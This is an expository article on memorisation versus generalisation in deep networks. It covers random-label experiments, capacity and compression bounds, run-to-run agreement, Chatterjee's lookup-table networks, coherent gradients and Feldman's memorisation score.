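### What the experiment refuted

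One explanation of generalisation had been limited capacity. If a network can represent only a few of the possible ways to label its training images, a good fit is unlikely to be an accident. Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of capacity for problems with two classes, makes this exact. Give each of the n training inputs a random label σᵢ of +1 or −1, find the function h in the model's repertoire that matches those labels best, and average the result over many random labellings:

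complexity = average over σ of the largest value of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ).

The complexity is 1 if the repertoire contains a perfect match for every labelling, and close to 0 if no function does much better than chance. The usual bound on test error is the training error plus this complexity plus a small term for random variation in the sample. Training on random labels comes close to measuring the complexity directly. The networks fit those labels almost perfectly, which suggests a complexity of about 1, and at that value the bound allows any test error.

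Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the capacity explanation can't be defended by saying that training only ever reaches a small part of what a network could represent. If the reachable part were small, training error would have to stay close to test error. Test error is bound to be high with random labels, so training error would have been high too, but it was nearly zero.

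Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network needs few parameters to fit arbitrary labels. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can assign any outputs to any n distinct inputs, each described by d numbers. To construct it, they first choose a direction along which the n inputs fall at n different places on a line. For each input they then add a hinge, a unit whose output is zero until just before that input's place and rises in a straight line afterwards. Only the first hinge is active at the first input, so its weight can set that output. The second hinge is active at the second input and all later ones, so its weight can correct the second output without changing the first. The remaining outputs are set in the same way, in order.

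For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this comes to 102,352 weights, while the smallest network in the experiment had 1.2 million. The construction is practically a lookup table, since it uses one hinge for each example and joins neighbouring outputs with straight lines. It proves that such a solution exists, but training may find quite a different one.

The older explanation also failed when regularisation was taken into account. Without regularisation, Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet it fell further, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but was still far above chance. Even with weight decay and dropout, the ImageNet network fitted 91% of the random labels. Zhang and colleagues concluded that regularisation helps generalisation but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

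Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that none of this required new theory. He shows that a Gaussian process, an older method based on kernels, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. He also points to long-established bounds that depend on how far the trained model can be compressed, whatever else it might have become. One of them holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

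test error ≤ training error + √[(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n],

where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the trained model. Writing down 50,000 random labels from ten classes takes about 166,000 bits, and a model that reproduces them all can hardly be shorter. The square root then comes to about 1.07, so the bound is useless, as it should be. If training on the true labels gave a model that compressed to 10,000 bits, the square root would be about 0.26, and a perfect fit would guarantee a test error of at most about 26%. By this measure, one and the same network can be simple after training on real labels and complex after training on random ones.

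Sterkenburg and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that appeal to the simplicity of a single model, because the length of a model's description depends on the language used. Wilson's bound holds for any language chosen before seeing the data, but it doesn't explain why training on real images should produce a model with a short description in that language.

### Whether networks do the same with real labels

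A network that can store 50,000 labels may not do so when the labels follow a pattern. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) used the behaviour of networks on noise as their standard for memorisation and looked for differences on real data.

If a network stored its examples one by one, no example should be much easier than another. To test this, researchers trained a perceptron for a single pass through the data, repeated this 100 times from different starting parameters, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. When noise replaced the images, the counts varied about as much as they would by chance alone. With real data, many examples were right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time, which suggests that some fitted a pattern the network had already learned. The counts for real images with random labels also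 varied more than chance would produce, so the network made some use of shared patterns even with random labels.

The order in which networks learn supports the same conclusion. Arpit and colleagues gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training examples and tracked accuracy on correctly labelled images held back from training. This accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. Over the same period, a growing share of images lay so close to a boundary between classes that an invisible change to the pixels could alter the prediction. The networks learned simple patterns first, and the function they computed became more complicated as they stored the exceptions.

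Arpit and colleagues then varied the strength of several regularisers on real and random labels. Dropout, especially combined with training on deliberately altered images, was the best at hindering the fitting of random labels, and could do so with little loss of accuracy on real ones. Zhang and colleagues had earlier seen a hint of this when AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels. Regularisation can therefore hinder memorisation more than learning, though it does not explain why networks generalise.

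These results are good evidence that networks do not treat real data like noise. They are weaker evidence against memorisation, because networks made only of lookup tables also behave differently on real and random labels.

### Agreement between runs as a test

Another way to find out what a network has done is to train it twice, with the same design and examples but different random starting parameters, and compare the two networks' predictions on new inputs. The test doesn't require the correct labels for the new inputs. If the training examples determine what to predict, the two networks should agree. Otherwise, the predictions must depend on the starting parameters or some other accident of training, and the networks will differ.

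Two networks can agree on new inputs without having learned a rule. Gu and Tresp (2019), in *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, point out that a nearest-neighbour model is completely determined by its examples and settings. Two copies will therefore agree on every new input, even if all the stored labels are random. Disagreement between memorising networks is more informative, since it rules out any method that labels a new input by its closest stored example under one fixed distance.

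Two networks trained on real labels, each with a test error of 20%, could disagree on anything from none of the test images to 40% of them. In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that the disagreement is close to the test error. For pairs of networks trained on the same images, the error was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement. With real labels, the training examples therefore determine most of the solution, but by no means all of it.

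Jiang and colleagues attribute this near-equality to calibration. If 80% of runs output "cat" for a certain kind of image and 20% output "dog", two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If 80% of such images really are cats and 20% are dogs, a single run is wrong with the same probability, because the true label is distributed like the output of one more run. Cover and Hart's proof used the same calculation, with the neighbour's label as a second draw from the true label's distribution. The equality may fail where it would be most useful. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, showed that calibration can get worse as disagreement grows, and that checking it on new data still requires labels.

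Gu and Tresp ran an early version of the test with random labels. They used an image generator to produce pictures that one network strongly assigned to a class, then showed those pictures to another network trained on the same data. Networks trained on true labels gave very similar outputs even when their designs differed, but those trained on random labels did not, even when only their starting parameters differed. Gu and Tresp summed this up as "One way to Learn" and "N ways to Memorize". Researchers have since compared image generators with one another in a similar way.

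Studies disagree on whether networks trained on random labels fit their training images in a shared order. Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2019), in *Let's Agree to Agree*, found that networks learn real images in much the same order and tend to make the same mistakes, but memorise shuffled labels in different orders. Pliushch, Mundt and colleagues (2021), in *When Deep Classifiers Agree*, measured agreement as the number of images that all five of their networks got right divided by the number that at least one got right. They found a shared order with random labels too, though it emerged more slowly, and they suggest that properties of the images are responsible. Networks that share an order on the training images can still disagree on new ones.

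### Twenty networks with the same random labels

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, ask whether a memorising network is a lookup table that stores each pair of image and label independently. They trained convolutional networks on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images under three conditions: true labels, random labels, and images replaced by random pixels. They trained 20 networks for each condition, differing only in their starting parameters.

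They measured disagreement by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Each network m gives a probability pₘ to every class, and p̄ is the average of these predictions over the M networks. With H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, the divergence is

H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ).

If all 20 networks give the ten classes equal probability, both terms are large and the difference is zero. If each network is certain but they choose different classes, the average is uncertain while the individual predictions are not, so the difference is large.

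With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks disagreed more for a while during training, then came to agree almost perfectly on the training images. On test images, they became increasingly confident and disagreed increasingly often, while accuracy stayed near chance. With random pixels, the networks disagreed about as much as if their preferred classes were independent and random. Networks trained on random labels disagreed somewhat less than that, so they may still have had something in common.

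As Attri and Guth note, this rules out a nearest-neighbour rule that uses one distance shared by all the networks, even if that distance is unknown. Each network might still look up the nearest image under its own distance, shaped by its starting parameters.

Disagreement between networks on new images does not by itself rule out a strict lookup table. Two Q-tables initialised with different random numbers would agree on the states they had visited often enough and disagree on all the others. The networks differ from such tables because fitting the training labels also made their predictions on new images more confident, although the labels contained no information about those images. Training never changes a table's rows for unvisited states.

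A memorising network may contain useful information even if its answers on new images are useless. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) reports Ketha and Ramaswamy's finding that probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal representation, can generalise better than the network itself in the memorisation setting.

### How often a network must see each example

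The second experiment in Attri and Guth tests independence more directly. In each epoch, the network sees every training example once. If each pair had its own place in storage, updates for other examples would not affect it, so the number of epochs needed to learn it would not depend on the size of the training set. A Q-table behaves like this. With a learning rate of 0.5 and a fixed target, five updates bring an entry 97% of the way to its target, regardless of the table's size. If examples competed for space, the number of epochs should rise with the size of the training set, and if they helped each other, it should fall.

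It fell. Attri and Guth used five sizes of training set, from 3,125 to 50,000 images, and recorded the epoch at which training accuracy first reached 95%. The results followed

t₉₅ = a + b/n,

where n is the number of training examples and a is the number of presentations that the formula approaches for very large sets. With a fixed batch size (the number of examples that share one update), b lay between 72,000 and 78,000 in all three conditions. The last two columns below apply the formula with b = 75,000.

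| Condition | a | Presentations at 3,125 images | Presentations at 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 10.3 | 34 | 12 |
| Random labels | 34.7 | 59 | 36 |
| Random pixels | 29.4 | 53 | 31 |

A fall in training loss is unsurprising with true labels, because what the network learns from one image of a frog helps it classify other frogs. With random labels, learning the label of one image doesn't help it predict the label of another, and with random pixels the images don't even share edges or textures.

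Multiplying the formula by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b, which may be a clue to the mechanism. The total is a fixed number of presentations per example plus about 75,000 start-up presentations for the whole set, or roughly 700 updates at 108 examples per update. Perhaps the network has to get its shared parameters into a workable state before it can store much, and any examples will do for that. The examples would then help one another only modestly, but they would still not be stored independently. Attri and Guth leave the mechanism open.

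Attri and Guth also raised the batch size and learning rate in proportion to the training set, which kept the number of updates per epoch roughly constant. The number of presentations still fell for true and random labels. For random pixels, the benefit disappeared in the larger sets, and networks given a quarter of the data or more did not finish memorising within 100 epochs. Because batch size and learning rate changed together, it is hard to tell which caused this. They ran each configuration only once, and all the networks were small convolutional ones trained on CIFAR-10. They present the formula as a description of these runs, not as a general law.

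Arpit and colleagues had found that their perceptrons instead needed more epochs as the training set grew, especially when noise replaced many of the images. Part of the difference may come from how they measured training time. They counted epochs until accuracy reached 100%, which depends on the slowest example, and a larger set will usually contain a slower one, even if the network stores every example independently. But the networks in Attri and Guth also reached 100% in fewer epochs on larger sets with random labels, so this measure cannot explain the whole difference. The two experiments used different network designs and different images, and either could account for the rest.

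## A network built only from lookup tables

Arpit and colleagues argued that networks do not simply memorise real data, because they behave differently on real and random labels. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee suspected instead that networks might memorise in both cases, and that memorising might itself lead to generalisation. To test the second idea, he built a classifier that only stores answers in tables. It has no distance measure, unlike the nearest-neighbour rule, and no parameters that training adjusts step by step. It classified 90% of new handwritten digits correctly on a task where guessing scores 50%.

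### Seven examples by hand

Each of Chatterjee's tables takes k bits as input and gives one bit as output. It has 2^k rows, one for each possible pattern of inputs. Training counts how often each pattern comes with the answer 0 and how often with the answer 1, and the table then outputs the more frequent answer. If the counts are equal, including when both are zero, a single coin toss permanently sets the output for that pattern.

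Chatterjee illustrates this with seven examples of three bits each. The pattern 000 occurs three times, with the answers 0, 1 and 1. The pattern 001 occurs once with the answer 1, 100 occurs once with the answer 0, and 110 occurs twice, with the answers 0 and 1. A single 3-input table looks like this:

| Pattern | Count of 0 | Count of 1 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
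| 010 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| 011 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 101 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | coin toss |
| 111 | 0 | 0 | coin toss |

The table gets five of the seven examples right. No function of the same three bits could do better, because 000 and 110 each appear in the examples with both answers. Adding input bits to a table can never raise its training error, even if those bits are irrelevant. But four of the eight rows here are blank, and the table's outputs for those patterns are guesses.

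Three 2-input tables can replace the single table. The first reads bits 1 and 2, the second reads bits 1 and 3, and the third reads the outputs of the other two. The target for all three is the final answer. Each cell below gives the count of 0, the count of 1 and the output, with an asterisk if a coin toss decided the output.

| Row | First table | Second table | Final table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1, 3 → 1 | 1, 2 → 1 | 1, 0 → 0 |
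| 01 | 0, 0 → 1* | 0, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 1* |
| 10 | 1, 0 → 0 | 2, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 0 or 1* |
| 11 | 1, 1 → 1* | 0, 0 → 1* | 1, 3 → 1 |

The example 110, for instance, falls in row 11 of the first table, which outputs 1, and in row 10 of the second, which outputs 0. It therefore counts towards row 10 of the final table. The network also gets five of the seven examples right, but only three of its twelve rows are blank.

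Smaller tables reduce the role of chance but don't eliminate it. For example, the input 010 did not appear in training. The second table doesn't read the middle bit, so it gives the same output as for 000, which occurred three times in training. The first table has a blank row for 010, and a coin flip happened to set its output to 1. Together the two outputs lead to row 11 of the final table, where three of four examples have the answer 1. If the coin had landed the other way, the input would have led to the final table's blank row.

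### Low digits and high digits

Chatterjee's main task was to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9, with every pixel reduced to black or white. His first network had five layers of 1,024 tables and a single output table. Each table read k = 8 outputs of the layer below, or eight pixels in the first layer. He chose these connections at random before training and never changed them. Training filled the tables one layer at a time, with the final label as the target for every layer. A run usually took less than 30 seconds.

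Because every table has the same target, we can score each one as a classifier in its own right. These are accuracies on the training images:

| Layer | Mean | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Output | 0.89 | – | – |

On the 10,000 test images, the network scored 0.87, so nearly everything it had stored carried over to new digits.

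There are two reasons for this. First, small tables have few rows to fill. With 256 rows and 60,000 images, an average row holds 234 examples. The examples are spread unevenly because pixels near the edge are almost always blank, but the majority answer in a well-filled row will usually hold for new images with the same eight pixel values.

The second reason is depth, which combines many weak guesses. If eight guesses were each right 60% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote with a coin toss for ties would be right 71% of the time. The second layer did slightly better, at 74%, which is possible because a table stores the best answer for each combination of guesses rather than just counting votes. By the third layer, the guesses are far from independent. Independent votes at 74% would reach 92%, but the tables reached only 83%. Chatterjee found that the outputs within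 a layer become more alike with depth. Because of this, the choice of random connections has almost no effect on the result, but each further layer also adds less.

### The size of the tables

Chatterjee then kept the layout and varied k, training each network once on the real labels and once on shuffled ones.

| k | Examples per row, on average | Training, real labels | Test, real labels | Training, random labels |
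|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15,000 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 3,750 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 938 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 234 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 59 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 15 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| 14 | 3.7 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.98 |

Test accuracy after training on random labels stayed between 0.50 and 0.54. With real labels, it peaked at k = 12 and then fell sharply as the network became more like a single giant table. At k = 16, each table has 65,536 rows, more than there are training images, so many rows must be blank. Many others hold only one or two examples, and the table repeats their labels even if those examples are atypical.

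Chatterjee illustrated the same effect visually by training 32-layer networks to tell whether a point lies inside a circle, with each of its two coordinates written as ten bits. With k = 10, the network fitted every training point but did not learn the circle. With k = 2, it learned a simpler shape that was slightly wrong in places, and it classified new points almost perfectly. Tables with k = 6 gave a reasonable compromise.

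### Comparison with other methods

Chatterjee also tried CIFAR-10, with one bit per colour channel and the first five classes against the last five. The reduction to single bits makes this task hard even for people. He used k = 10 here, and the table network reached 0.79 on its training images. The test accuracies for both tasks were:

| Method | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 photographs |
|---|---|---|
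| Convolutional network | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| Table network | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A random forest combines many decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions. Logistic regression and naive Bayes both add up evidence from individual pixels. The table network beats these two simple methods on both tasks, but on digits it makes five times as many errors as the convolutional network. Its score of 0.90 is also slightly inflated because it is the best of eight test scores.

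The nearest-neighbour rule has a large advantage on digits, where counting differing pixels is a good measure of similarity. The advantage disappears on photographs, where this is a poor measure. Adding a nearest-neighbour search to the table network did not noticeably improve its score on photographs.

Telling two classes apart was easier. For 31 of the 45 pairs of digits, the best table network scored above 0.98, and for the hardest pair, 4 and 9, it scored 0.95. For pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, scores averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.61 for cats and dogs to 0.85 for frogs and ships.

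### Counting the possible networks

A classical way to explain a small generalisation gap is to count the functions that training could have produced. A table with k inputs has 2^k rows, and each row outputs 0 or 1, so there are 2^(2^k) different tables. With the connections fixed in advance, n tables can form at most 2^(n·2^k) different networks.

For any one network chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading a sample can be. The chance that the network's accuracy on m random examples differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The chance that this happens to at least one network in the whole collection is at most that number times the size of the collection. Setting the product equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

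ε = √[(n·2^k·ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2m].

With probability at least 1 − δ, every network in the collection, including the one that training picks, has a gap of at most ε. The formula has the same form as the compression bound for neural networks, since n·2^k bits are enough to write down every table.

Chatterjee's networks have n = 5,121 tables and m = 60,000 examples. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.34 for k = 2. Raising k by 2 quadruples the number of rows, which doubles the bound, to 0.69 at k = 4 and 1.38 at k = 6. The gap cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative from k = 6 onwards. Even at k = 2, where training accuracy is 0.66, it guarantees a test accuracy of only 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, which is worse than guessing. The measured gap at k = 2 was zero to two decimal places.

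The bound at k = 2 is weak partly because most of the tables it counts cannot affect the answer. The output table reads two tables, those read at most four, and so on down to at most 32 in the first layer, so at most 63 tables matter. With n = 63, the bound drops to about 0.04, which guarantees a test accuracy of 0.62. The same correction at k = 4 leaves up to 1,365 tables and a bound of 0.36, which is still too weak to guarantee better accuracy than guessing. Counting tables therefore explains generalisation in the smallest network, whose answer depends on at most 64 pixels, but not at k = 12, where the network could fit most random labels and the gap was still only 0.09.

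Chatterjee suggested that an explanation for larger k might come from stability, meaning that replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model. A single example can change the majority in a row of 234 examples only if the count is nearly even, but an example that is alone in its row decides that row's output.

### What follows for neural networks

The table network needs k = 12 to fit 82% of random labels, but only k = 4 to fit 81% of real ones. Real data is therefore easier to fit even for a method that only fills tables, so a neural network that fits real labels more easily than random ones may still be memorising. This removes one argument against the view that networks memorise, but it isn't evidence for that view, because two systems can show the same pattern of accuracies and work quite differently inside.

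How much the table network memorises is also debatable. A row that holds the majority answer for 234 images contains very little information about any one of them. "Memorization" describes Chatterjee's procedure well, but at small k the tables mostly store information shared between examples, like the values in a Q-table. The best network, with k = 12, is harder to judge because it had room for most of the random labels and still predicted well.

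Chatterjee and Mishchenko (2019), in *Circuit-Based Intrinsic Methods to Detect Overfitting*, looked for signs of lookup tables in neural networks. They converted networks trained on MNIST into circuits of 35 to 52 million logic gates. In a circuit for one lookup table, every training example has its own wire, which carries a 1 for that example and a 0 for all the others. Flipping such rare signals whenever they occur reduces the table's training accuracy to chance.

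The neural networks did not behave like this. Even in one trained on shuffled labels, about 90% of the training examples produced no signal unique to them. When Chatterjee and Mishchenko flipped every signal shared by at most 64 examples, accuracy fell by about 45% in that network, by 20% in a network trained for 100 epochs on real labels, and by 1.4% in one trained on real labels for only two.

The test has serious limits, most of which Chatterjee and Mishchenko point out themselves. The result depends on how the circuit is built, and a random forest fitted to random labels did better on the test than a neural network that generalised well. Someone could also disguise a lookup table by building it as a tree of evenly balanced switches. The comparison was with one giant table. They did not try a network of small tables in which examples share rows, which might also pass the test. In a later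 talk, *Using Logic to Understand Learning*, Chatterjee (2021) concluded only that neural networks contain more common patterns than a simple lookup table would.

### Coherent gradients

If networks find common patterns even in random data, something in training must pick them out. Chatterjee (2020) proposed in *Coherent Gradients* that averaging gradients does this. The gradient for an example lists how quickly its error would rise as each parameter increased. Gradient descent averages these lists over many examples and moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the average error. Changes that would improve many examples add up, so they are larger in the average than changes that would improve only one.

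Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, demonstrate this with a weighted sum of six features, whose weights all start at 0. There are four training examples, with answers of 1 or −1. Each has a private feature that matches its answer. In the "real" data, all four share a sixth feature that always matches the answer. The average gradient for the shared weight is four times as large as for each private weight, so the shared weight grows four times as fast. Training ends when a private weight and the shared weight add up to 1, at 0.2 and 0.8 respectively.

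A fifth example, held back for testing, has a private feature whose weight is still 0, but it also has the shared feature, so the model predicts 0.8 times the correct answer. In the "random" data the shared feature is missing, every private weight used in training grows to 1, and the prediction for the fifth example is 0. Private weights of 1 would have fitted the real data equally well, but gradient descent starting from 0 doesn't reach that solution.

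To measure this in large networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski divide the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the single gradients, and multiply by the number of examples m:

coherence = m × |average g|² / average |g|².

The result is 1 if all the gradients are at right angles to each other, so that a step for one example doesn't help the others, and m if they are identical. It is roughly the number of examples that benefit from a step for one example, including that example itself. In the small example, it starts at 2.5 for the real data and 1 for the random data.

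In ResNet-50, a residual network, coherence measured on 50,000 ImageNet photographs peaked at about 40. When random pixels replaced the photographs, it usually stayed below 5. Coherence was briefly high at the start even with random pixels, which Chatterjee and Zielinski attribute to poor starting parameters that all the examples help to correct. This fits the start-up overhead that Attri and Guth's formula suggested for memorising networks.

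The results for AlexNet were less clear. Its coherence on random pixels also reached 40, though the peak for real photographs was more than twice as high. In the first layer, coherence was near 1 for random pixels but not for real photographs, so an average over the whole network can hide the part that stores single examples.

Better evidence comes from changing the training. Chatterjee and Zielinski split the examples into small groups and, for each parameter, used the median of three groups' gradients instead of the average. This removes changes that come from only one group. When they replaced half the ImageNet images with noise, ordinary training fitted everything, but median training learned only the real images. When all the images were noise, median training learned nothing.

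Weak gradient directions therefore seem to be necessary for memorising noise in this network, but they account for much less of the gap between training and test accuracy on ordinary data. On the unaltered photographs, the median reduced that gap only from 47 to 43 percentage points. Chatterjee and Zielinski also derive a bound on the gap from coherence, but call it extremely loose. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes them as saying earlier that the link between coherence and generalisation "is complicated". *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning* (2025) extends the idea to models that produce their output one step at a time.

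### Tables trained by gradient descent

Every hidden table in Chatterjee's network is trained to predict the final label. A neural network can instead learn intermediate features that are useful to later layers, which Chatterjee calls a key difference between the two. More recent table networks, which engineers want because they run fast on simple chips, learn such features by gradient descent.

A two-input logic gate is a table with four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates. *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026) describes how Petersen and colleagues train networks of these gates. They replace each gate with a smooth formula. AND, for example, becomes a × b, so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.72. Each position in the network has a probability for each of the 16 gates. Gradient descent adjusts these probabilities, and after training each position keeps only its most probable gate.

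The accuracy of such a network depends on how its tables are connected as well as on what they contain. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports a method that learns both. On MNIST, a network trained this way needed 8,000 gates to reach about the same accuracy as one with 384,000 gates and fixed random connections.

On the full ten-class CIFAR-10 task, the first network of this kind reached 62% accuracy, and the best one trained from scratch reached 86%. Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026), in *ResoLUT*, reached 95.66% by starting from an ordinary trained network. They replaced its layers one at a time with trees of four-input tables, and trained each new layer partly to reproduce the output of the layer it replaced. They also used the original network to determine which bits each tree reads. In a smaller version, choosing these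 bits at random lowered accuracy by 15.6 percentage points. The final network also contains counters that add up the tables' outputs and pass whole numbers from layer to layer, so it isn't made purely of tables.

With half as many tables, the converted network scored 95.59%, while the original network scored 96.81%. Tables can therefore hold a function that generalises almost as well as a good neural network. However, the conversion copied a function that gradient descent had already found, and any function of four bits fits in a table of 16 rows, so the result does not show that the original network worked by looking things up.

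## When storing rare examples improves predictions

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) argues that on many natural datasets, a learner can get close to the lowest achievable test error only by storing the labels of examples that are the only ones of their kind, including some that will never be useful. Chatterjee's table network seems to give a reason to distrust single examples, since its test accuracy fell once many rows held only one training example.

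### One example of a kind

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for example, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the distribution a long tail. The standard model of such a distribution is the Zipf distribution, in which the frequency of the i-th most common item is proportional to 1/i. Feldman assumes that the learner isn't given the frequencies in advance, and that it can't predict a subpopulation's label well until the training data includes at least one example from that subpopulation.

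In a sample of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. Such an example may come from a subpopulation with a frequency of about 1/n, which will probably appear again in a test set of similar size, or it may be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that nothing like it will appear again. Storing the label improves predictions only in the first case, but a learner cannot tell the two cases apart from a single example. It can only be sure of keeping the useful labels by storing both kinds.

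The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking codes at Bletchley Park, shows how many future predictions could benefit from storing rare examples. Suppose that among 10,000 training examples, 2,000 subpopulations appear exactly once and 500 appear exactly twice. If we remove one example at random, there is a 2 × 500 / 10,000 = 10% chance that it came from one of the 500 pairs, leaving exactly one example of its subpopulation. A new example comes from the same source as the removed one, so about 10% of future cases belong to subpopulations that the learner has seen once. By the same reasoning, about 2,000 / 10,000 = 20% belong to subpopulations it has never seen.

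If there are ten equally common classes, any learner can only guess on that 20%. On the 10%, a learner that stores every label is always right, while one that treats single examples as noise has to guess and is right a tenth of the time. The second learner's overall accuracy is therefore 9 percentage points lower.

Feldman's theorem puts a price on each single example. Let τ be the average true frequency of a subpopulation that appears once in the sample. Then

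expected test error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (expected number of single examples the model gets wrong).

In the example above, τ is 10% / 2,000, or 0.5/n. For a Zipf distribution with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, Feldman calculates that τ is about 0.47/n. Roughly 17% of those examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. With ten classes, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the unavoidable error of about 15%.

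How much error ignoring single examples adds depends entirely on the frequencies of the subpopulations. Suppose instead that half of all cases come from ten common subpopulations and the other half from a million equally rare ones. A sample of 10,000 would contain nearly 5,000 single examples, but each would come from a subpopulation that accounts for only one future case in two million. Storing all of them would help with about 0.25% of future cases. The Good–Turing estimate gives the same answer, because only a dozen or so subpopulations would appear exactly twice in such a sample. Feldman proves that ignoring single examples adds negligible error whenever no subpopulation has a frequency near 1/n.

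Storing single examples remains the best policy even if a tenth of them carry a wrong label, because the recorded label is still right 90% of the time. In a common subpopulation, however, storing a wrong label can do harm, because the other examples there show the right one.

The argument also requires that a model's prediction on a stored example carry over to new examples from the same subpopulation, which Feldman calls coupling. Without it, storing a photograph's label wouldn't help, since two photographs are almost never identical. The nearest-neighbour rule has this property, unlike a plain lookup table. Feldman thought neural networks were likely to have it too, but the theorem can't establish that.

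### The memorisation score

To say which labels a model has memorised, Feldman compares training with an example and training without it. The score of example i is

mem(i) = P(correct on i after training on all examples) − P(correct on i after training on all examples except i).

The probabilities account for the randomness in training, such as the starting parameters. A clear photograph of an ordinary bee scores about 0, because a network trained without it would still label it correctly. A photograph of a bee that looks like no other bee in the training set scores close to 1. The average score over examples and possible training sets equals the expected generalisation gap.

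A model can contain a copy of an example that has a low memorisation score, because the score measures only whether the model needed the example to get its label right. The nearest-neighbour rule stores every example, but an example scores 1 if its closest neighbour has a different label and 0 otherwise. The rule's test accuracy on Chatterjee's digit task was 97%, so only about 3% of its stored images would count as memorised.

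### Thousands of networks on random subsets

Estimating the score directly would mean retraining a network several times without each example, which would take millions of training runs for 50,000 examples. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) needed far fewer runs because they trained each network on a random 70% of the examples, so every run gave information about every score. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 small training photographs in 100 classes. About 2,800 of these networks were trained with any given image and about 1,200 without it, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that image estimates its score. They also trained 4,000 networks on MNIST and 2,000 on ImageNet. The estimates are probably a little higher than the scores for the full datasets would be, since an image is more likely to be the only one of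 its kind in a smaller set.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images scored 0.3 or more. On CIFAR-100, 36% scored above 0.25. MNIST had far fewer high scores, as expected for a dataset with little variety and thousands of examples per digit. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabelled examples.

Feldman and Zhang then removed the highest-scoring images and trained again. Without the top 32% of ImageNet, test accuracy fell by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 when they removed the same number of images at random. The difference is modest, but notable because the high-scoring group contained many mislabelled images. Removing an image also takes away everything else the network could have learned from it, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of memorising its label.

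Their second test is closer to the theory. They estimated each training image's influence on each test image, meaning how much it raises accuracy on that image. They then looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
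| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in these pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images that depend on a single training image | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depend on one training image, and in most pairs the two look alike. For CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang removed all the training images in the pairs, at most 2% of the training set. Test accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. This is good evidence for coupling in neural networks and against the idea that fitting odd examples is always wasted effort.

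Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the images. CIFAR-100 has many near-duplicates, and influences above 0.4 almost always came from these or from photographs taken in the same session. But more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and those pairs mostly showed similar things photographed separately. The removed images were also selected for their effect on this particular test set, so removing them would probably worsen predictions less on a new one.

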